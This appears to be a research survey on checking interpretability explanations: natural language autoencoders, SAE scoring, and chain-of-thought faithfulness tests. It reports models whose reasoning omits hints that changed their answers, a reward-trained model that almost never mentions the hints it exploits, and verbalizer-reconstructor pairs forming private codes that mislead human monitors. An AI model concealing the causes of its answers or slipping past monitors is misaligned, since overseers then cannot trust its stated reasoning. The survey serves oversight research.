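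The explainer is an agent that chooses inputs, observes the outputs and revises its hypothesis. A second language model grades a description in words by reading it and picking which of three examples came from the function. It does this ten times, and guessing gives 33%. For functions on numbers and strings, the agent also writes code, which a program can check exactly.

GPT-4, the best agent, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code succeeded on 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions, while its descriptions of the same string functions scored 82%. Describing a function is easier than programming it, but Schwettmann and colleagues also note that vague or slightly wrong descriptions can still score well on the three-way choice. An explanation that misses the exception for South America can still get most of its ten items right, since only two test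 the exception. The accuracy figure therefore depends on how strictly someone judges a match, even when the answer is known.

GPT-4's score also depended on its starting inputs. On functions that respond to a subject, it scored 56% when it had to find its own inputs and 89% when it started with ten words, two of them relevant. Without those words, it tended to try simple ones like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to *The New York Times*.

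*FIND* measures whether explanations are right. It doesn't test whether a score predicts their accuracy, although its functions would suit such a test. These functions have no internal activations resembling those of a trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two methods that come closer to a trained network. One compiles a simple program directly into a model's weights, and the other trains an ordinary model so that its internals follow a chosen explanation. Other researchers implant faults in a model and see whether an investigator can find them. Chanin uses artificial activations with 16,384 known feature directions, some common and most rare, to check whether SAE benchmark scores track how well each SAE recovers those directions. This can validate some SAE scores, but not explanation scores, because the artificial activations don't come from any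 text.

Published research is another source of known answers, but a risky one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent's conclusions with those of human researchers on six tasks from earlier papers about circuits in language models. The two appeared to agree well, but Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, showed signs of having memorised the answer to at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial cues without running the relevant experiments.

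### Partial answers for real units

For some real units, part of the explanation can be checked against independent evidence. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies SAE features in a model that predicts protein structure. Each explanation names a class of residues (the amino acids that make up a protein) and a structural or functional context, and biological annotations provide answers for many of these.

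A language model judged the features by intruder detection. Of the 25 features that picked out particular residues most precisely, it found 14 interpretable, compared with only 1 of the other 111. The paper cautions that this doesn't validate the judge independently, because the judge mostly detects residue identity. The claims about context did less well. Five failed, although two of those failures are based on only four and seven residues. Five more, most often about cell membranes, had no matching annotation. When an explanation names both a residue and its context, a good score is therefore much weaker evidence for the context than for the residue.

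Brain research allows a more direct test because the fitted module is separate from the brain it models. SASC's voxel explanations had an average score of 1.27 on the fitted modules. When Singh and colleagues used the explanations alone to predict the recorded brain responses, the average rank correlation was 0.033. They expected a low correlation because a short phrase matches few moments in a story, and 0.033 is clearly above zero, but it is a much weaker result than the score suggests.

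Some of the same researchers later tested explanations of this kind with new brain scans in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024). They chose 17 voxels in each of three people and had a language model write stories in which each paragraph matched one voxel's explanation. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, compared with an expected maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for a typical voxel.

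An explanation could succeed without being specific. Three brain regions known to respond to places each responded to the paragraphs written for the other two. Antonello and colleagues then looked for explanations that distinguished the regions, and new scans confirmed them for two of the three. The 80% success rate also may not hold for voxels in general, because the 51 voxels came from those whose responses the fitted models predicted well.

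## Scoring an explanation by rebuilding the activation

Researchers who explain a single activation rarely know what the right description would be. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) therefore score each description without labels or human judges, by testing how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the second model succeeds, the description must have contained information about the activation. But a description can be informative in this sense and still be false, and several studies have measured how often that happens.

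### The round trip

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) at Anthropic and trained them on three Claude models and several open ones (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* reads a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation $h$ in place of one token, and writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor*, which has only the layers up to the one $h$ came from, reads $z$ without the original text and produces a guess $\hat h(z)$ at the activation.

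All activations are first scaled to length 1. Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation and the guess, and the usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0. Suppose the average activation has length 0.6, which makes the denominator $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. If the guesses also have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with their targets, the squared distance is $2 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$ and the FVE is 0.69.

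Untrained copies produce nonsense, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about there. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the answer. Claude saw only the text, so its answers were guesses about the activation. This stage usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

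The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original, which makes the better explanations more likely. The reconstructor keeps training on the new explanations at the same time. A penalty for drifting too far from the word choices learned in the supervised stage helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

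Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the objective does not require the explanation to be readable or related to the content of the activation. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the verbalizer's output did degenerate into garbled text while FVE went up.

### Anthropic's case for the score

The case for NLAs depends on evidence that explanations improve as reconstruction does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on five tasks where they knew what information the activation should contain. Performance rose with FVE on all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. They point out that a language model with the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results help compare NLAs but don't show that NLAs beat other methods.

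They also tested whether the two models had developed a hidden code. If the verbalizer were passing information through odd word choices, then paraphrasing the explanation, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French should destroy that information. FVE fell only slightly after these changes, and the drop did not grow during training.

The explanations contained many false claims. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about details. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle the passage did not mention. Deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the trend was noisy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. They advise reading explanations for themes, trusting claims more if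 they recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

### Starting from false descriptions

If good reconstruction required true explanations, an NLA that began with false ones would have to correct them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers followed Anthropic's recipe but told Claude to write entirely false statements related to each text. For a notice about a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the NLA's claims were true of 1,000 new texts.

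| Claude's descriptions | FVE after supervised stage | Final FVE | True claims after supervised stage | Final true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although 99.3% of one's claims were false and the other made true claims about ten times as often. A user could not have told from the FVE alone which was more truthful. The normal NLA also became less truthful during reinforcement learning, while its FVE rose.

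Training did remove some kinds of bad content. In another version, every description from Claude ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the sentence disappeared from the NLA's output within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. A sentence that appears in every explanation can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it takes up limited space. But a false statement can help if it varies with the text. For example, if Claude tends to place textile crafts in Portuguese fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn to treat a mention of such a village as a sign that the text is about textiles.

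Another, simpler explanation is that a few true words may be enough for a decent reconstruction. Even when Claude was supposed to make everything false, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that learned only from the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67.

The experiment used one fairly small model and a fifth of the usual training texts, and even its normal NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's best. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about themes were true, as were 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. But that NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, so better reconstruction can't explain its greater accuracy.

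### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether reconstruction depends on individual claims. The subject was a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each claim $c$ in an explanation $z$, Dingeto changed that claim alone to a false alternative, giving $z_{\neg c}$, and measured the fall in a reconstruction score $\tilde r$ that is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match:

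$$\Delta(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

Suppose an explanation that mentions the year 1519 scores 0.84. If changing the year to 1619 lowers the score only to 0.83, the reconstruction hardly depends on the date.

The explanations scored 0.84 on average. But of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when flipped, and only 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02. When Dingeto masked the content words, the score collapsed, while paraphrasing left it largely intact. So the score depends mostly on the explanation's general subject matter.

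Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control with topics the activation was known to encode, the method detected only 28%. If the flip test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, but the control worked differently, so this is only a rough guide. Flipping one claim at a time also has the same weakness as ablating one part at a time. If two claims carry the same information, flipping either one alone may change nothing.

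Why would so few claims matter? Part of the answer seems to be that the details are barely present in the activation. Probes that Dingeto trained on the activations recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. A verbalizer that has learned to write specific sentences must then fill in details from somewhere else. (Li and colleagues found that earlier verbalizers may use their own knowledge.)

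### Private codes

A claim can also be false and still matter to the reconstruction. Dingeto demonstrated this with small models trained on texts made from templates, such as a story with blanks for certain facts, so that the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed *private codes*. As a hypothetical example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the text mentions a lamp, and the reconstructor might learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". The reconstructor would then rebuild the activation perfectly from an explanation that misleads human readers.

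To detect codes, Dingeto compared how often the reconstruction depended on the wording with how often the wording was true. The first share was higher by 0.30 to 0.80. One code used a blank whose contents came after the activation in the text, so the target model computed the activation without access to them.

Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had been trained separately from the pair. The share of claims involved in codes that mattered to the reconstruction fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23. True claims continued to matter. If the new reconstructor had just been worse, the true claims should have mattered less too.

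A paraphrase test like Anthropic's could miss this kind of code. Translating "The object is a mirror" into French preserves its meaning, so a code based on that meaning would remain intact.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule such codes out. Let $V$ be the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, and let $\sigma$ be any consistent relabelling of texts, such as exchanging "lamp" and "mirror" everywhere. If the verbalizer's output goes through $\sigma$ and the reconstructor undoes the change before reading, then

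$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The reconstructions and the scores based on them are unchanged, but a person reading the text at face value now reads different claims. The proof doesn't show that training will produce such an NLA. The supervised stage and the penalty on drifting from it both favour ordinary English, but that reassurance comes from the training method, and the score adds nothing to it.

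### Useful and unsupported at once

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on three open models and measured usefulness and truth separately. To measure usefulness, they had a language model use only the explanation to answer questions about the source text or about what the target model did next. To measure truth, they had a second judge compare each claim in the explanation with the source text and record whether the text supported it. A third judge read only the explanation and counted writing faults.

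The usefulness test included pairs of similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation such as "someone lent a book" doesn't help the judge answer who lent it. Lek and colleagues measured the ratio between the probability the judge gave the correct answer when shown the right explanation and the probability it gave when shown the other text's explanation. This ratio was typically between 2 and 3 after the supervised stage and rose to between 3 and 11 within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, so the explanations came to contain more specific information.

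Unsupported claims and writing faults increased over the same training. An index combining the two had a correlation with FVE of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The faults got worse as FVE improved, but these high correlations are not strong evidence that one caused the other, since any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

Anthropic's four released NLAs for open models show the same combination. The judge could use their explanations to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, but between 76% and 93% of their claims had no support in the source text. One text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. A Qwen NLA's explanation was clearly about someone's real name, but it gave three wrong ones (Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell).

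Some claims counted as unsupported may be true, because an explanation can correctly report what the model is about to write even if the preceding text doesn't support it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat on Claude, whereas the studies of open models found that accuracy declined. The difference could come from the models, the judges or details of the training. The only rise in accuracy these studies found with the standard reward was from 0.08% to 0.7%, in the NLA that started from false descriptions.

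### The blind spot in squared error

Besides letting false claims through, the reconstruction reward can fail to credit true ones. Lek and colleagues derive this from the loss. An explanation $z$ usually fits many activations, so let $H$ stand for an activation drawn from those that fit, and let $u$ be the reconstructor's guess. Both have length 1, so

$$\|H - u\|^2 = \|H\|^2 + \|u\|^2 - 2\,H \cdot u = 2 - 2\,H \cdot u$$

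Averaging over the activations that fit the explanation gives $2 - 2\,\mu(z) \cdot u$, where $\mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[H \mid z]$ is their mean. The best guess points in the same direction as the mean, which makes the product $\mu(z) \cdot u$ equal to the mean's length:

$$\min_{\|u\|=1} \mathbb{E}\big[\|H - u\|^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

The best achievable loss therefore depends on the explanation only through the length of this mean. A description that rules out many possibilities without changing the mean gets no extra reward.

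Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. The four directions cancel out, so the mean is zero and the best expected loss is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also cancel out, so the loss is still 2. The explanation "right or up" contains the same amount of information, since it also rules out two of the four directions, but the mean of right and up is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with a length of about 0.71, so the loss falls to 0.59.

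Possibilities will rarely cancel out exactly in a real model, so most informative statements should earn some reward. The derivation shows that this reward isn't proportional to the information. It doesn't explain why NLAs make false claims. A more relevant fact is that most false claims worsen the reconstruction only slightly or not at all.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score has a more basic problem than noise. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from text that identifies it, even if the text doesn't describe what the activation does in the target model. Suppose the first half of an explanation describes the state as active on apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second half describes the model as choosing to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough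 to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would have little effect on the score.

The other example comes from an earlier study of Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas and then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". This tests a claim about what the activation does. The descriptions "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got there. If a reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each, they would score equally.

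Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator would take such text as testimony about why a model acted, when the test only checks whether the text identifies the activation.

The best evidence against them comes from Anthropic's steering experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude gave even numbers. Editing the explanation to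 say that even numbers are penalised produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did.

Šekrst and Geld reply that the explanation was tested by steering, and that a wrong description of the same state could have earned an equally good reconstruction score. They add that the second experiment shows that the state influences the answer, but not whether the state is a belief about rewards or just a representation of the instructions. Both points seem right, but the experiments also show that some NLA explanations pass a causal test, which is more than identification requires.

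They also read the deletion results as evidence for their view. False claims on the right topic mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning. True claims mattered most, perhaps only because they are the closest in meaning. The experiment can't separate closeness from truth, and it included only claims about the input text.

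Denamganaï tested the distinction more directly, using real conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote a short true account of each conversation, and a monitor then tried to pick it out from eight others. In the identification test, the others were true accounts of different conversations. In the discrimination test, they were copies of the true account with one or two claims made false. Wording alone can give the answer away, so Denamganaï also measured how well each monitor did with evidence from the wrong conversation, and reported

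$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

where $A$ is the share of false accounts that the monitor ranks below the true one, and $A_0$ is that share with the wrong evidence. If $A_0$ is 0.60 and $A$ is 0.65, the gain is 12.5%.

For Qwen, monitors reading the NLA's explanations had gains of 58% to 74% on identification. On discrimination, a language model reading the explanation had a gain of 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge reading the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%, so the task was not too hard. Other ways of turning an activation into text did little better than the NLA. Private codes don't explain the result either, because on Qwen's explanations a reconstructor from the other NLA did no worse than Qwen's own. (Gemma's own reconstructor did have an advantage on Gemma's explanations, which suggests some private conventions there.)

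These results fit the claim that NLAs identify without explaining, but they are not decisive. An explanation can fail the discrimination test because it omits the altered detail, even if everything in it is true. Lek and colleagues also found that explanations increasingly distinguish pairs like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", so they contain some fine distinctions. The two findings are compatible because a conversation has many more details than a description of a single activation can include.

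The accounts in the discrimination test also concern the input text, whereas Šekrst and Geld focus mainly on claims about what the model is doing. Denamganaï tested one question of that kind, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and determined the correct answer by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little of this information.

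### Rewarding more than the mean

Lek and colleagues' repair, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a different task. It receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation, and has to work out what noise was added. The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over noise levels $\lambda$, from almost pure noise to an almost clean copy:

$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\|^2\, d\lambda$$

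Here $x_\lambda$ is the noisy copy, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of it.

In the example with four directions, suppose the true direction is right and the noisy copy lies between right and up. Without an explanation, the best guess is somewhere between the two. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, so the guess moves towards right and the error falls. An explanation can now raise the reward even if it leaves the mean unchanged. Here the reward rises by about $\log 2$, the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

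| Target model and method | Classification accuracy | Unsupported claims | Writing faults per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard NLA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard NLA | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard NLA | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

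Flow-NLA kept nearly all the usefulness, although it was 2 to 4 points worse at predicting the behaviour of Qwen and Apertus. Unsupported claims stayed at or below the level they had reached after the supervised stage. Flow-NLA prevents most of the deterioration but doesn't make the explanations reliable, since well over half of the claims still lack support. Bazzani and Mossing added factuality supervision, whereas Flow-NLA's reward has no term for truth. Lek and colleagues caution that the new reward may not account for the entire improvement, because the comparison involved other differences. It is also unclear why rewarding more information should reduce false claims, and this effect doesn't follow from the derivation of the blind spot.

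### Training the target model instead

Dingeto tried training the verbalizer to make claims that matter to the reconstruction. The reward went up because the verbalizer restructured its sentences, while the separate test of individual claims showed no improvement. Dingeto's alternative, *RECAP*, trains the target model itself. Small linear predictors read one of its layers and try to report chosen facts, such as which words have recently appeared, and their error becomes part of the training loss:

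$$\text{total loss} = \text{language-modelling loss} + w \times \text{predictors' loss}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the predictors count. This pushes the model to store the chosen facts where a simple probe can find them.

On the template texts, new NLAs trained on the modified models described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, which was trained on ordinary text. New probes detected the chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, and language modelling barely got worse. But only about 45% of the words that a new verbalizer reported were actually present, compared with 6% without RECAP.

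The probes were more useful than the verbalizer. Dingeto simulated an adversary that replaced true words in an explanation with false ones, choosing the replacements that lowered the reconstruction score the least. This removed about 87% of the scoring penalty. A probe on the RECAP model still detected the false words with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

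RECAP works only for facts chosen in advance, and it requires training the target model. The effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. RECAP also shows only that the model stores a fact, and in Dingeto's test, changing the activation that held the chosen facts barely affected behaviour. A verbalizer is also less necessary where a probe can already read a fact reliably.

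### Passages that the target model can check

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoid the learned reconstructor altogether. Their language model writes passages to activate a given direction, and the score of a passage $x$ for a direction $v$ is the closest match between $v$ and the target model's activation $h_t(x)$ at any token:

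$$s(v, x) = \max_t\, \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

The target model stays fixed, so the writer can't develop a private code with it, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the check. For held-out activations, a single passage reached a cosine of 0.80 (after subtracting the average activation), and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match in 10 million tokens of ordinary text reached 0.60. Text from an NLA reached 0.64 to 0.74, though NLAs aren't trained for this test.

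The passages are also informative to a reader. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built steering vectors for 334 known concepts and asked a judge to pick each vector's concept from ten candidates. The judge was right 95.8% of the time with the generated passages, 92.8% with NLA explanations and 61.4% with passages found in a corpus. For SAE features, however, an explainer wrote worse descriptions from the generated passages than from corpus passages. The method also failed to activate 6.5% of the features. Among passages generated for small modifications that make a model respond to a secret trigger, 69% named the trigger when it was a topic like violins, but none did when it was a three-digit number.

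A passage makes no claim about the activation, so it can't be false in the way that an NLA's explanation can. But if every passage for a direction is an apology, the direction might represent apologies, bad news or a polite tone, and we can't tell which from the high cosines.

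## Testing the reasons a model gives for its own answers

In Denamganaï's experiment, the explanations from natural language autoencoders never mentioned the hint that had caused a model's answer. Researchers use the same kind of hint to test explanations that the target model itself writes. A model can explain its answer afterwards, when the explanation can no longer affect the answer, or it can write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call *chain of thought*. Both kinds of explanation are easy to obtain and read, but either can be plausible without being faithful.

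### The hint test

The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, records the answer, then asks again with a cue that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". Only the questions on which the model switches to C count, because removing the cue changes the answer there. The result is

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose stated reasons acknowledge the cue}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

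If the cue switches 150 answers out of 500, and the reasoning acknowledges the professor in 45 of those cases, the rate is 30%.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) traces the test to Turpin and colleagues (2023). Some of the cues Turpin and colleagues used were open suggestions, and others were patterns, such as a set of worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning.

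A fail means that the stated reasons leave out something that changed the answer. The model isn't necessarily hiding it, since Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model may not recognise a pattern like "always (A)" and so can't be expected to report it. A pass means only that the model reported this one cue, and its other stated reasons may still be false. A model that always mentioned the cue, whether or not it affected the answer, would also score 100%, so a good test includes cases where the cue made no difference. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) accounted for such false positives and still found that reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, mention cues significantly more often than other models.

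The best-known figures come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who used six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results. When a hint had influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. A model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

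Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six types of hint. The rates at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking traces but only 28.6% of their answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. But the models might just be summarising, since their answers are usually much shorter than their thinking.

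### Who decides what counts as acknowledgment

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. The studies used different prompts and versions of the model, but the choice of grader can affect scores just as much. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared three graders on the same 10,276 switched answers. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns and passed the cases they missed to a panel of three language models. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

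| Target model | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with the panel and seventh with Claude. The graders disagreed most about hints in which someone suggests an answer. The panel accepted 97.3% of those cases and Claude 53.9%, so they agreed on 56.5%. Two graders with these acceptance rates would agree on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

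$$\kappa = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06$$

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all the disagreement went one way. In 883 cases only the panel saw an acknowledgment, and in 2 cases only Claude did. A chain of thought can note that a professor suggested C, go through the options and settle on C "because of the second clue". The professor is in the text, but not as a reason. Claude's stricter standard is closer to what most readers mean by faithfulness, though it also requires more judgement, and no independent answer key shows that Claude judged well.

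### Damaging the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues took a different approach in 2023. They changed the chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed with it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe the four versions of the test:

- *Early answering* cuts the reasoning off before it reaches the answer.
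- *Adding a mistake* puts an error into one step and lets the model continue from there.
- *Filler tokens* replace the whole text with dots.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the first part and has the model write the rest again. Here the answer should stay the same.

For the first three, the drop in the probability of the original answer is a finer measure than whether the answer changed. If that probability is 0.90 with the reasoning intact and 0.40 with the reasoning replaced by dots, the drop is 0.50.

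A pass shows that the answer depends on the written reasoning. It doesn't show that the reasoning is an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, because a biased argument can also sway the answer. A failure is harder to interpret. Suppose a model writes "3! = 1×2×3 = 6", the researcher changes the 6 to an 8, and the model still answers 6. The model may not have used the written reasoning, or it may have corrected the error. Parcalabescu and Frank add that chain of thought only slightly improved accuracy in Lanham and colleagues' experiments. A model that can answer from the question alone will fail the test even if its written reasoning matches what it does internally.

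A related test by Tutek and colleagues (2025) changes the model instead of the text. It trains the model to forget the knowledge in one reasoning step, then checks whether the model's answer changes. A change suggests that the model was relying on that knowledge. But the test can't detect causes that are missing from the written reasoning.

### Leaving out a cause and stating a false one

Suppose a professor's hint changes a model's answer from B to C. One chain of thought gives the reason that C fits the second clue in the question and doesn't mention the professor. Another includes the sentence "I ignored the professor's suggestion and worked it out from the clues." Both fail a strict hint test, even though the first explanation is incomplete and the second is false.

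Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that most claims of unfaithful reasoning confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A network's computation is spread over many parts, so any short account of it has to omit something. On three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers failed their hint test. Zaman and Srivastava then ran two of the other tests on these failures. In many settings, over 20% of the failures passed the filler-token test, and the highest rate was 60%. For one Llama model, at least half of the failures that could be given the unlearning test passed it.

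They also had each model answer every question 128 times and calculated how often at least one of $k$ samples would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, and $c$ is how many of those mention the hint. For the professor hint, the figure approached 0.9 for a Gemma model at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For hints given as metadata or as black squares beside an option, more samples barely raised the figure. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

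Zaman and Srivastava are right that omission and falsehood are different faults, but these results are less reassuring than they seem. If each sample had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 samples would mention it 89% of the time, but someone who reads a single chain of thought would miss the hint 87% of the time. A model can also pass the filler-token test while rationalising. If the hint leads the model to write a one-sided case for C, which then leads it to answer C, the reasoning does affect the answer but leaves out the hint that shaped it. Their own causal analysis found that hints can act through reasoning that never mentions them.

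How much an omission matters depends on the reader's purpose. An explanation that leaves out the professor is still useful to a student who wants to know why C is right, but it lacks the fact an auditor needs to check whether the model defers to authority.

### Inserting words and comparing inputs

Atanasova and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations given after an answer mention words that changed it. A helper model inserts words into the input until the target model's answer changes, and the explanation of the new answer fails if it doesn't mention the inserted words. As in the hint test, a failure means that the explanation omits something that affected the answer. But the inserted words may have led the model to rely on another part of the text, and an explanation that cites that part could be correct. The usual check also looks only for the exact words, so it misses synonyms.

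Passing the test can mean very little. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) describes a scoring method that counts a model as faithful when it keeps its original answer. If the insertions change only 10% of the answers, the score is still 90% even when the explanations never mention the insertions.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, *CC-SHAP*, involves no edits designed to change the answer. It gives each input word a Shapley value, which is the average change in the model's output when that word is present, taken over many combinations of the other words. It does this for the answer and again for the explanation, converts both sets of values to shares, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. Suppose the shares for three input words are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the answer, but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the explanation. The similarity is

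$$\frac{0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07}{0.54} \approx 0.33$$

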